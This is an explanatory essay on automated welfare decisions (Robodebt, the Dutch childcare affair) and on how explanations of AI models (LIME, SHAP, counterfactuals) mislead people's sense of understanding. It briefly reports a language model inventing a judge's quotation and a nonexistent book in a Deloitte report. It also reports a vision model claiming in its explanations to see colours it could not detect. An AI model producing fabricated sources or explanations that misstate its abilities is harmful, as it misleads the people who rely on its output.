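The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) summarises surveys of more than 3,200 people in the US and the UK, in which welfare recipients were more sceptical of AI-supported decisions than non-recipients. Non-recipients overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers rewarded them for judging realistically. A minister or software designer who has never claimed benefits could easily make the same mistake.

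Institutions are partly responsible for low public awareness, since people cannot question a system they haven't been told about. According to an opinion article in Computer Weekly, the public has very little information about algorithms that UK departments use in decisions about sickness benefits, pupils at risk of dropping out and offenders' sentences.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government ran an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. Recipients reported their earnings every two weeks, and their payments depended on those earnings. The tax office held only annual figures, so the scheme divided each person's annual earnings by 26 and compared this fortnightly average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher and the person did not prove it wrong, the scheme calculated a debt.

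Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and then lost her job. She claimed benefits in the second half and correctly reported that she earned nothing. Averaged over the whole year, her income was A$1,000 a fortnight, so the scheme would treat her as having concealed A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no income.

She would see only a letter about a discrepancy and then a demand for money. The letters did not make clear that the debt was based on an average. To contest the debt, she might need payslips from several years earlier, which officials themselves had previously requested from employers.

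Recipients complained publicly from late 2016. In 2017 a member of the appeals tribunal began ruling that an average could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal and the tribunal did not publish the rulings, so they helped few other people. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for a debt it had claimed from one recipient, Deanna Amato. A royal commission later found that the welfare department's lawyers had raised doubts about averaging in 2014, before the scheme started.

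The Robodebt scheme claimed money from more than 400,000 people. It has cost the government over A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people are in line for compensation. The royal commission heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the scheme pursued them for debts.

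Robodebt was a simple rule, not AI. Anyone could apply it with a calculator, and a payslip was enough to show when it was wrong.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a machine learning model, trained on past applications for childcare benefit, to predict which new applications were likely to contain errors. The model gave each application a risk score, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

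The officials saw the score but not the reasons for it, so they began with a suspicion they couldn't explain. Parents saw even less. They learned that the authority had stopped their benefit or wanted it back, but often not what was wrong with their paperwork. Some who requested their files received pages of blacked-out text.

The repayment rule ruined families. The authority interpreted the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs had to return the entire year's benefit, and the highest administrative court supported this interpretation until 2019. Some parents owed tens of thousands of euros because of a small shortfall or a missing document. The model did not select all of the families. In the case that first exposed the affair, a fraud team had targeted about 300 families because they used the same childcare agency.

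Those families' lawyer, the national ombudsman, journalists and two members of parliament worked for years to expose this. A parliamentary inquiry called it an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The Dutch data protection authority found that using nationality in the risk model was discriminatory. Tens of thousands of parents have since qualified for compensation of at least €30,000 each, and the total cost is in the billions of euros.

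Awareness remains patchy even after a scandal of this size. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights* (2026) reports that nearly two in five Dutch respondents did not know they could ask for a human to intervene in an automated decision.

### A consultant's report with invented sources

In July 2025 the Australian employment department published a 237-page report on the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or other obligations. The department had agreed to pay the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 for the report. Deloitte's staff had used a language model in preparing it, but the first version did not disclose this.

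Readers saw ordinary footnotes and quotations. One quotation was attributed to the judge in Deanna Amato's case, which had brought down Robodebt, but the judge had never written it. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, became suspicious when he saw a colleague credited with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The book did not exist, and Rudge eventually found up to 20 errors.

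After a reader who happened to know the field well noticed the errors, Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used AI and refunded part of its fee. The department said the recommendations still stood, and there is no evidence that any jobseeker lost money because of the errors.

### Was opacity the cause?

Robodebt's victims could not tell how the government had calculated its figures, although the method could be explained in one sentence. The opacity came from secrecy, the first of Burrell's three sources, rather than from complexity. Many recipients would have seen the error at once if the government had told them, "We divided your annual income by 26."

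In the Dutch case, a faithful explanation of each score could have exposed the role of nationality much earlier. It would not have made the repayment rule less harsh or protected the families the fraud team had picked out. Deloitte's language model is by far the hardest of the three systems to understand, but its errors were the easiest to check, since anyone could look up the book.

These cases make it hard to blame the complexity of AI for most of the harm. But somebody managed to expose these cases, and failures inside complex models may be less likely to be discovered. If a lender's model wrongly rejects one good applicant in 50, each of those applicants gets an ordinary refusal and has no reason to compare it with anyone else's.

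Errors come to light faster when many people can see them at the same time. When the Covid-19 pandemic stopped exams in England in 2020, the exam regulator used a formula to set A-level grades, on which university places depend. According to ITPro's *Half of UK adults don't trust computer algorithms*, the formula marked down 36 per cent of young people. Students had a good idea of what grades to expect, and thousands received their results on the same morning. The government abandoned the formula within days. In a survey soon afterwards, 53 per cent of UK adults said they did not trust algorithms to decide matters such as welfare and education.

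### Too little caution, or too much?

Many people act on AI answers they find hard to verify, and most do not know about the systems that may judge them. This may suggest that the public underrates the risks of unchecked AI, but experts do not put overreliance near the top of their own lists. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth when all the experts chose their top concerns for the next five years, but 20th in severity, which experts rated only for the risks they knew best. A risk that ranks low in severity can still do a lot of harm if it is common enough, and chatbots answer an enormous number of questions.

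The public and AI researchers name similar dangers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares a 2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers around the world with a 2023 survey of the UK public. Both groups most often named disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime. But only 9 per cent of researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28 per cent of the public.

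The public and researchers disagree mostly about AI's benefits. Thirty-six per cent of the public, but fewer than 1 per cent of researchers, did not think AI could improve people's lives. Researchers know more about the technology, but they have also built careers on it, and they cannot tell from how a model works how carefully a welfare office will use it.

Some answers look too cautious. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Eighty-one per cent still wanted both, 14 per cent wanted only the human and 3 per cent wanted only the AI. The 14 per cent would be choosing the less accurate reader. Wanting both is reasonable because a doctor and a machine may miss different tumours, but it becomes a mistake if the doctor often overrules the machine when the machine is right.

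Refusing AI altogether also has a drawback, because the people who would decide instead make mistakes and have prejudices too. In the Ada Lovelace Institute survey, 44 per cent of respondents saw less discrimination as a possible benefit of AI in lending. A lender can test whether a given model is fairer than a loan officer by comparing their errors, and people have good reason to withhold their trust until it has done so.

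The public's preferred safeguards are sensible but incomplete. If Australia's welfare department had told recipients how it calculated their debts, many could have objected sooner. Keeping a human in charge is less reliable than disclosure. Dutch officials reviewed applications flagged as risky by hand, but a reviewer who sees only a high score has little basis for a decision except the suspicion the score creates.

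## Why do shallow explanations feel like understanding?

A caseworker who sees the reasons for a risk score has more information than one who sees only the score, but she may also wrongly feel that she understands the model. Psychologists documented people making this kind of mistake about how zips and can openers work long before anyone studied it in AI.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Most people think they know roughly how a zip works. When asked to write down the steps, many get little further than "the teeth lock together". In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

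*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a procedure in which participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding and then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step account of how the item worked, in which each step had to cause the next. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* says the researchers illustrated the scale with sample explanations of a crossbow worth 1, 4 and 7 points.

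People rated their understanding of can openers lower after writing explanations than before. Nobody had told them anything new in between, so trying to explain must have changed their minds.

Ratings fell much less for other kinds of knowledge. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, note that adults judge themselves far more accurately on facts, stories and procedures. Someone who says she can name the capital of France or cook pasta is usually right. If the cause were a general tendency to boast, people would have overrated their grasp of film plots as well. Rozenblit and Keil concluded that people have particular trouble judging how well they understand causes. By that reasoning, someone who uses a chatbot at work may judge quite accurately how well she can write prompts but overrate her grasp of how the chatbot produces answers.

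Rozenblit and Keil suggested four causes of the illusion. Chromik and colleagues apply two of them to explanations of AI, and the other two are easy to apply as well.

Shallow explanations feel like understanding partly because people mistake knowing the names of parts for knowing how they work. Someone who can point to the slider and the teeth of a zip feels she has explained it. A chart of important factors is mostly names. A loan applicant recognises "credit history" and "dependents" and sees a number beside each, but the chart does not show the model's hundred decision trees.

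People also overestimate how much they will remember of what they see. While a chart is on the screen, a lender can look up the reasons for any score, and this feels like knowing them. Once the chart is gone, she has only a few rules of thumb from the cases she remembers, and these may not fit the next applicant.

Another cause is that explanations have no obvious end. A person who can name a capital city knows the answer is complete, but an account of a mechanism can always go a level deeper. If a chatbot recommends a laptop and explains why in three sentences, the reader can't easily tell how much it has left out.

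Finally, people recall facts and follow procedures every day but rarely have to explain anything complicated, so they seldom discover that they can't. Most users of an AI system accept or reject its output without ever having to explain it.

Later researchers have added that people confuse what they know with what others know. Wilson cites an experiment in which participants rated their understanding of invented phenomena higher when they heard that scientists understood them and that the information was easy to get. Depending on other people's knowledge usually works well. Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, points out that people get by with sketchy theories partly because they can judge which experts to rely on. But even experts don't fully understand large neural networks.

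### Testing the illusion on a loan model

Chromik and colleagues adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to the loan model with a hundred trees. Forty people from a university mailing list took part by video call with a supervisor, and 107 people with degrees took part online on their own. Most people in both groups reported no practical knowledge of AI.

The participants played private lenders on a website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, one per row, with the model's predicted risk of default for each applicant. The table explained the predictions by colouring its cells. Red cells had raised the risk, blue cells had lowered it, and a stronger colour meant a larger effect. Hovering over a cell showed the exact figure. Software had calculated these figures by taking the difference between the applicant's risk and the average risk, then dividing it among the applicant's details. Participants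 could also load another 16 requests, or invent an applicant and see what the model predicted.

The online group first studied the table without colours for about five minutes. Both groups then explored the coloured version, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked and answered the eight prediction questions. At the end they saw their answers next to the model's. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage.

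| Average self-rating after | Supervised group (40) | Online group (107) |
|---|---|---|
| Studying scores without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online group answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly and the supervised group 2.85, while random guessing would have averaged 1.86. So participants had learned something about the model, but still got about two-thirds of the questions wrong. The online group was more confident in its answers than the supervised group, despite scoring slightly lower.

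Six of the supervised participants thought aloud as they worked, which shows where their understanding went wrong. They looked for cells with unusual colours and built rules from them. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk. These rules often missed another factor, such as gender. Some participants assumed that if having two dependents changed the risk in one direction, having more would change it further in the same direction, and they called the AI illogical when they found a case that broke the pattern. All six noticed that factors affected one another, but they often misjudged how much.

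Most of the online group's confidence came before the explanations. Participants initially rated themselves 4.33, above the level defined as knowing the relative importance of each factor, and their ratings rose by only 0.42 points after they saw the explanations. Some of that rise may have come from spending longer with the table, since no comparison group spent the extra time without explanations. The researchers also did not test anyone before showing the explanations, so the colours may have improved people's predictions as well as their confidence. The experiment cannot show which improved more.

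### Is it the same illusion?

In Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, people discovered the gaps in their knowledge by trying to explain. Something similar happened in Chromik and colleagues' supervised group, whose average rating fell by 0.65 points after the writing task. The online group's rating hardly changed after the writing task, but fell by almost a full point after people saw how many questions they had got wrong.

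A disappointing test result would lower almost anyone's opinion of their knowledge, including their knowledge of capital cities. Online participants who got five of the eight questions right, nearly twice the average, still tended to lower their ratings. They may have discovered that they understood less than they thought, or they may have considered five out of eight a poor mark. The online result is therefore good evidence of overconfidence, but weak evidence of the specific illusion Rozenblit and Keil described.

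Chromik and colleagues think the online participants put in too little effort to notice the gaps in their understanding. Those participants spent an average of 6.7 minutes on the writing task, compared with 10.9 minutes in the supervised group. Low effort is a plausible explanation, but the groups also came from different places, and people may be more modest when somebody is watching.

The AI experiment also differs from the original because Chromik and colleagues' participants had just received explanations, whereas Rozenblit and Keil asked people about familiar objects without explaining them first. Educational videos are a closer comparison. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that learners are especially likely to overrate their understanding when someone explains something to them, because they assume that following an explanation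 at one level means they also understand the level beneath it. A lender who can follow "the risk is higher because of the credit history" may make the same assumption.

### What does a fall in self-ratings measure?

Even the original effect may not mean what it seems to. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments in which people rated their understanding of six things, explained only one of them and then rated all six again. In the first experiment, with 240 people and six mechanical devices, including a zip and a helicopter, trying to explain one device lowered people's ratings of the others too. The average rating fell from 3.99 to 3.60 for the explained device and from 3.99 to 3.45 for the other five.

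In the second experiment, a comparison group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. Their ratings of their own understanding also fell, from 3.56 to 3.37, about half as much as in the group that wrote explanations. The third experiment covered devices, natural events and economic questions, and explaining something in one of these areas lowered people's ratings in the others. People who explained how a speedometer works rated their understanding of speedometers slightly higher afterwards, but their understanding of everything else lower.

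The usual account, that writing an explanation exposes gaps in a person's knowledge of that subject, doesn't explain why writing about zips would make someone less confident that they understand helicopters. Meyers and colleagues suggest that a feeling of ignorance may spread from one subject to others, or that the illusion may just be general overconfidence. Their experiments cannot distinguish between these.

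Wilson objects that Meyers and colleagues had people re-rate everything on one page, which invites comparisons between the items. The criticism is fair, but it probably doesn't account for the result. Wilson's own experiment used a different procedure, in which people explained six of twelve devices, and ratings fell even further for the unexplained devices than for the explained ones. In a second experiment, some of the drop remained a week later.

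These results weaken the loan experiment's evidence that people found gaps in their understanding of the model. Chromik and colleagues had no group that copied out a text. The online group's fall after the writing task was 0.14 points, close to the falls of 0.19 and 0.15 that Meyers and colleagues saw when people explained nothing. The supervised group's fall of 0.65 is too large to explain this way, though part of it could reflect a general feeling of ignorance that has little to do with loans. The prediction test avoids this problem because predictions are right or wrong regardless of how ignorant participants feel.

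People may also interpret the question differently from the researcher. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker wants to know which button to press and has no interest in radio waves. Similarly, a person who rates her understanding of a chatbot six out of seven may mean, perhaps correctly, that she knows how to get useful answers from it. Chromik and colleagues reduced the risk of such misinterpretation by defining points on their scale. The risk is greater in surveys that only ask whether people understand the basics of AI.

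### Explanations with nothing in them

An explanation may influence people even when it tells them nothing. In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of people waiting to use a photocopier. People agreed more often when the request came with a reason, even one as uninformative as "because I have to make copies". The uninformative reason no longer helped when the person asking had a lot of pages to copy.

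*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) looked for a similar effect in a prototype app that gives nutrition advice. The study divided 30 people into three groups. One group received no explanation, one received a real explanation and one received an empty explanation. An empty explanation in such an app might read, "We recommend this meal because our algorithm selected it for you."

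Eiband and colleagues found that empty explanations could produce similar levels of trust to real ones. However, the study had only about ten people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also measured how much people said they trusted the app, not whether they felt they understood it or actually did. The stakes were low too, since people were only choosing a meal. Langer's result for larger favours gives reason to doubt that an empty explanation would work as well on somebody who had just been refused a mortgage.

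### Explanations that hide a fault

Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, tested whether explanations help people notice a system's fault. They used AI systems that answer questions about pictures and give a reason for each answer. For some questions, they secretly gave the systems a black-and-white picture while participants saw it in colour. The researchers kept only questions that a system answered correctly with the colour picture and wrongly with the black-and-white one, so that the missing colour could account for the mistake.

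In one example, the system had to name the season in a picture of a sunny green scene. It answered "summer" for the colour version. For the grey version it answered "fall", saying that the trees were green and the grass was dry. It had no colour information, but trees are usually green, so it called them green anyway.

Eighty people saw only the answers and another 80 also saw the explanations. Both groups rated whether the system recognised colours, shapes and materials, whether it understood the scene and how competent it was overall. For the grey pictures, the group that saw explanations gave higher ratings on everything, including colour, although the researchers had expected the explanations to reveal the problem with colour. Depending on the system and the set of pictures, the average rating was 0.24 to 0.63 points higher for colour and 0.28 to 0.45 points higher for overall competence,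 on a five-point scale.

When the answers were wrong, even participants who saw explanations rated the systems' competence at only about 2 on average. Not all the higher ratings were mistakes. The researchers had removed only colour, so a higher rating for recognising shapes may have been closer to the truth. The colour rating is the clearest error, because the system could not detect colour in those pictures and the explanations made people more inclined to think it could.

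The researchers asked people to rate the system but did not test whether they could predict its answers. However, the researchers knew that the colour information was missing, so they could compare one of the ratings with the facts, which is not possible in most studies of this kind. The test was also hard because each person saw a mixture of colour and grey cases, so nobody could watch a single system fail on colour repeatedly.

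### When a language model does the explaining

Language models make it easy to explain almost anything, including another explanation. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people graphics that explained the outputs of AI systems in seven situations. Participants saw some graphics alone and others with an accompanying text written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, they rated their understanding 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale and their trust 0.26 points higher. The increase appeared in all seven situations and was largest among people who had seen the fewest such graphics before.

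Truss and colleagues measured how well people felt they understood but did not test their understanding. The text may well have helped, since some of these graphics contain hundreds of coloured dots, and a newcomer needs to be told what they mean. But GPT-5.6 Sol worked from the graphic and some background information, without examining the AI system. If the graphic misrepresented the system, a clear description would repeat the error and make it more convincing.

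Fluent wording may increase the feeling of understanding more than understanding itself. In Hong and Roth's experiment, evidence rewritten as fluent prose helped an AI predictor much less than a plain quotation did, though people may respond differently. Truss and colleagues could have tested this by asking their participants to predict a few new outputs.

Truss and colleagues also calculated that much of the increase in trust came through the increase in felt understanding. But they did not vary felt understanding independently, so the calculation cannot establish that it caused the increase in trust. A person who likes a well-written paragraph may rate both higher.

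A chatbot can also leave people overconfident about the subject they asked it about. *Overconfidence without Understanding* describes an experiment in which 102 university students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions. One group first put the questions to a custom version of ChatGPT, whose answers the researchers had fixed in advance. A second group received the same answers directly, and a third received nothing. All the students then wrote their own explanations and rated them.

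Students in the chatbot group had the largest gap between their predictions and their later ratings of their explanations. Their explanations were also less accurate than those of the group that read the same texts without a chatbot. So this experiment did test understanding, but of the subject rather than the AI.

Since the words were the same, getting them from a chatbot must have made the difference. Students who can ask again at any time may read less carefully. They may also count what they can easily look up as something they know, a habit that *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* links to search engines and AI. The experiment does not show which of these happened. It was also small, and students who used a chatbot for weeks might learn to read its answers more carefully.

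### The easiest explanations to read

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested whether accurate explanations would solve these problems. They used two types of model simple enough to explain exactly and told 200 people that the models predicted the risk of diseases such as diabetes. Each person saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained enough information to settle only one of the two statements.

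For example, one chart showed how much each medical measurement mattered to the model overall, but not whether higher values raised or lowered the predicted risk. It therefore supported a statement that blood glucose mattered most, but not one that a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the risk.

People were best at answering questions about an explanation's content when it was a diagram of how the prediction changed with two measurements (85 per cent correct) or the importance chart (68 per cent). They did worse with a counterfactual explanation (53 per cent) or a description of the model's full structure (50 per cent). They also rated the diagram and the chart as easier to understand.

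People found it much harder to recognise what an explanation left out. Even with counterfactual explanations, where they did best, only 39 per cent correctly answered that they could not tell, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing among the three options. They found the diagram and the importance chart easier to read but scored lower with them. Xuan and colleagues conclude that people can easily read too much into an explanation that is easy to follow.

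Some of those mistakes may have come from what participants already believed rather than from the charts. Most people have heard that being overweight raises the risk of diabetes, and a participant could have agreed with the statement for that reason, despite instructions to rely on the explanation. But the same thing would happen in a clinic or a bank, where people already have opinions about what makes someone ill or unlikely to repay. When an explanation mentions a familiar factor, they can use those opinions to fill in what it leaves out.

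Confidence was little help in spotting the mistakes. People who correctly answered questions about what an explanation contained were more confident than those who answered incorrectly. But on questions about what the importance chart left out, people who wrongly drew a conclusion were more confident than those who saw that they couldn't.

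## Do lists of important factors show how a model decides?

People who studied Chromik and colleagues' coloured loan table overestimated how much they had learned from it. Yet the figures behind the colours were correct, in the sense that the software had calculated what its designers intended. Whether such figures also show how a model decides depends on the method that produces them.

### LIME

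*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that uses a model simple enough to read to approximate how a complex model behaves on inputs similar to one case. LIME works on any model because it only needs to feed in inputs and collect the outputs.

Suppose a program sorts online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and someone wants to know why it chose atheism for a particular post. LIME makes thousands of copies of the post, deletes different words from each and runs the program on all of them. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original. It then looks for a formula that adds up one number for each word still present and comes as close as possible to the program's outputs. To do this, it minimises the total, over all the copies, of

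weight × (program's output − formula's output)²

so errors on copies close to the original count most. A cap on the number of words, perhaps ten, keeps the formula short. The numbers in the formula are the explanation: a large number for a word means that, in posts much like this one, the word pushes the program strongly towards its answer. For a picture, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

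Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a formula of this kind cannot capture everything. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro" because of the colour of the whole picture, no single patch explains the label. If the model's behaviour is complicated even among near-copies of the case, no simple sum will describe it accurately. Someone also has to decide how fast the weights shrink as the copies become less similar, and there is no obviously correct choice.

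### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among its members according to what each one adds. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a version for AI models, which Chromik and colleagues used for their loan table. In SHAP, the team members are the input factors, and the winnings are the difference between one person's score and the average score.

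The method works as if you were guessing an applicant's score while someone revealed her details one at a time. You start with the average for all applicants. When you learn that she has three dependents, you change your guess to the average for applicants with three dependents. Once you know everything, your guess equals her actual score. Each detail gets credit for the change it caused, but the size of that change depends on what you already knew, so the method averages each detail's credit over every possible order.

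For a model with n factors, the Shapley value of factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of factors that leaves out i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of factors in the set. The term v(S) is the average score of people who share the applicant's details for the factors in S. The second bracket is therefore the change in the guess when i is revealed after S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. (The exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by all those below it, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.)

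### A worked example

Suppose a lender's model uses only two yes-or-no factors, A and B. The four possible kinds of applicant are equally common, and a higher score means a higher risk.

| Applicant has | Risk score |
|---|---|
| A and B | 90 |
| A only | 30 |
| B only | 70 |
| Neither | 90 |

An applicant with both factors scores 90. The average score across the four kinds of applicant is (90 + 30 + 70 + 90) / 4 = 70, so the Shapley values for A and B must add up to 20 points.

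When A is revealed first, the guess falls from 70 to 60, because applicants with A score 90 or 30, an average of 60. A therefore gets −10. Revealing B then raises the guess from 60 to 90, so B gets +30.

If B is revealed first instead, B gets +10, because applicants with B score 90 or 70, an average of 80. Revealing A then raises the guess from 80 to 90, so A also gets +10.

Averaging over the two orders gives A = (−10 + 10) / 2 = 0 and B = (30 + 10) / 2 = +20, which add up to the 20 points.

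A chart of these values would show a bar for B and nothing for A, and the applicant would naturally conclude that A made no difference to her score. But without A she would have had only B and scored 70, which is 20 points lower. Without B she would have scored 30, which is 60 points lower.

The Shapley values correctly divide the gap between her score and the average applicant's among the facts about her, averaging over all the orders in which someone might learn those facts. But she wanted to know what would have happened if one fact had been different and the rest had stayed the same. The zero for A also hides that A raises the score by 20 for people who have B and lowers it by 60 for people who don't.

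This misreading is common in practice. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) describes people who read a factor chart correctly but then mistake it for advice on what to change.

### Why the numbers can mislead for any complex model

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that the problem extends far beyond two-factor models. Its theorems apply to every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the person's score and a baseline, such as the average score. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate contributions from its factors, each factor's number depends only on that factor's contribution. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients is a method for neural networks that adds up the model's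 sensitivity to each input along a path from a blank input to the real one.

According to the main theorem, someone who sees only these numbers cannot in general do better than random guessing at predicting how a small change in one factor affects the score. The proof relies on the fact that the numbers depend partly on how the model treats people who are nothing like the applicant. One can therefore keep the model the same for people similar to her and change it for others until her attribution takes any chosen value.

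If the lender's model gave people with neither factor a score of 10 instead of 90, the applicant would still score 90 with A and 70 without it. But the average over all applicants would fall from 70 to 50, and her Shapley value for A would rise from 0 to +10. The chart would then show a bar for A, even though A's effect on her score had not changed.

A positive attribution therefore does not mean that increasing the factor would raise the score, and an attribution of zero does not mean that the factor has no effect, though both inferences are common. Bilodeau and colleagues found the second mistake in published medical research by Liu and colleagues, who had analysed the eligibility rules for cancer trials and concluded that rules with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the trials' survival results.

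The theorem shows that misleading models exist, but not how often real ones mislead. It also assumes a model flexible enough to behave one way on cases similar to the applicant's and another way on other cases. Neural networks are that flexible, but a model that multiplies each factor by a fixed number and adds the results is not.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They then changed one factor at a time and checked whether the attributions predicted how the output changed. Shapley values and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every test. LIME and other methods based only on the model's behavior near the case being explained did much better on some of the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

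They suggest changing the input and running the model again instead, as Karvonen and colleagues did when they renamed the variables in a piece of code. This answers the question directly but can take many runs. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model reacts to ten pixels where a watermark might appear on an X-ray. A better than 90 per cent chance of detecting a reaction requires about 20,000 runs, even assuming that the output never changes abruptly.

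### Different methods, different lists

LIME can give different answers for the applicant with both A and B. Its formula has one number for each factor and can't fit all four scores exactly, so the best fit depends on how much weight the other kinds of applicant get.

| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0 | +20 |
| LIME, all four kinds of applicant weighted equally | −20 | +20 |
| LIME, weight cut to a third for each factor that differs | 0 | +40 |
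| Effect of having the factor, with the other unchanged | +20 | +60 |

As LIME puts less weight on people unlike the applicant, its numbers approach those in the last row. With equal weights, LIME would show A as having lowered her risk. The model is the same in every row, and the arithmetic is correct in each.

Professionals often run into such conflicts. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used these tools, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a refused loan where one method showed a bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against it. In a follow-up study, Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86 per cent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary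 rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

The disagreement persists in recent work, though it is only partial. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes a credit model for which LIME and SHAP shared eight of their ten most important factors overall but ranked them differently. LIME ranked owning a home first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. Under SHAP, the five largest factors accounted for only 67 per cent of the total attribution, so a chart of those five would have left out a third of it.

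*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement to assumptions that users rarely see. Every method needs a baseline to compare a case with and a definition of a missing factor. Shapley values, for example, come in two versions. When the calculation includes an applicant's high income but leaves out her debts, one version fills in the debts of other high earners, and the other uses the debts of applicants in general. The two versions are only sure to agree when the factors are unrelated, and income and debt are usually related.

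Sarpong and Commey conclude that it is often meaningless to ask which method is right, because the methods calculate different things. This defends the mathematics but does little to help someone reading a chart headed "most important factors". In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue that the heading itself is the problem. Researchers have proposed many formulas for the everyday idea of importance, and their results differ too widely for them all to express the same idea. Bordt and colleagues compare this with the p-value, a common measure in statistics. Scientists misread p-values even though they have an exact meaning, so a number without a clear meaning is likely to be misread even more often.

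Preparing the data differently can also change a model's explanation. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, kept the type of model the same but grouped people's ages into bands. Depending on the test, between 45 and 94 per cent of people had a large change in their SHAP value for age even though their predicted class stayed the same. The order of the factors hardly changed, so in this case the ranking was much more reliable than the SHAP values themselves. LIME's results varied so much between runs that, in four of the six tests, grouping the ages changed them no more than rerunning LIME did.

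### When the lender retrains the model

Rankings are less dependable when two factors carry much the same information. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider a credit model that uses both income and the ratio of debt to income. Because the two are closely related, training runs that use the same data and differ only in their random numbers may produce equally accurate models, one relying mostly on income and another mostly on the ratio.

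A ranking faithful to each model must put income first for one and the ratio first for the other, so it changes when the lender retrains. If the ranking stays the same, it must either be wrong about one of the models or tie the two factors, which leaves it incomplete. Caraker and colleagues turned this argument into a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such factors can be faithful, stable and complete. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent had unstable rankings.

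Caraker and colleagues stress that SHAP correctly calculates the Shapley values of each individual model. They propose training at least 25 models and averaging the results, which makes reversals rare but leaves ties between interchangeable factors. The average is useful to a researcher who wants to know which factors predict default. It is less useful to a refused applicant, because only one model scored her and the average may not describe that model.

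### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the result, which avoids the vague idea of importance. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. Software can find such a change without a description of the model's inner workings, by searching for the input closest to the real one that gets a different result. Bordt and colleagues count counterfactuals among the few explanations that answer a clear question.

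In the two-factor example, suppose the lender refuses anyone with a risk score above 75. The applicant with both factors would have been accepted without A, with a score of 70, or without B, with a score of 30. Her Shapley value of zero for A did not show the first of these. But if she took both statements as advice and removed both A and B, she would score 90 and be refused again. Each statement is true only if everything else stays the same, a condition that Wachter and colleagues include in their definition.

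They also recognise that one decision can have many valid counterfactuals, and suggest giving people several. Which ones to give depends on what counts as a small change, and there is no natural way to say whether a £15,000 rise in income is smaller than a move from a temporary to a permanent job. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) ran ten search algorithms on a single credit applicant and got widely varying answers.

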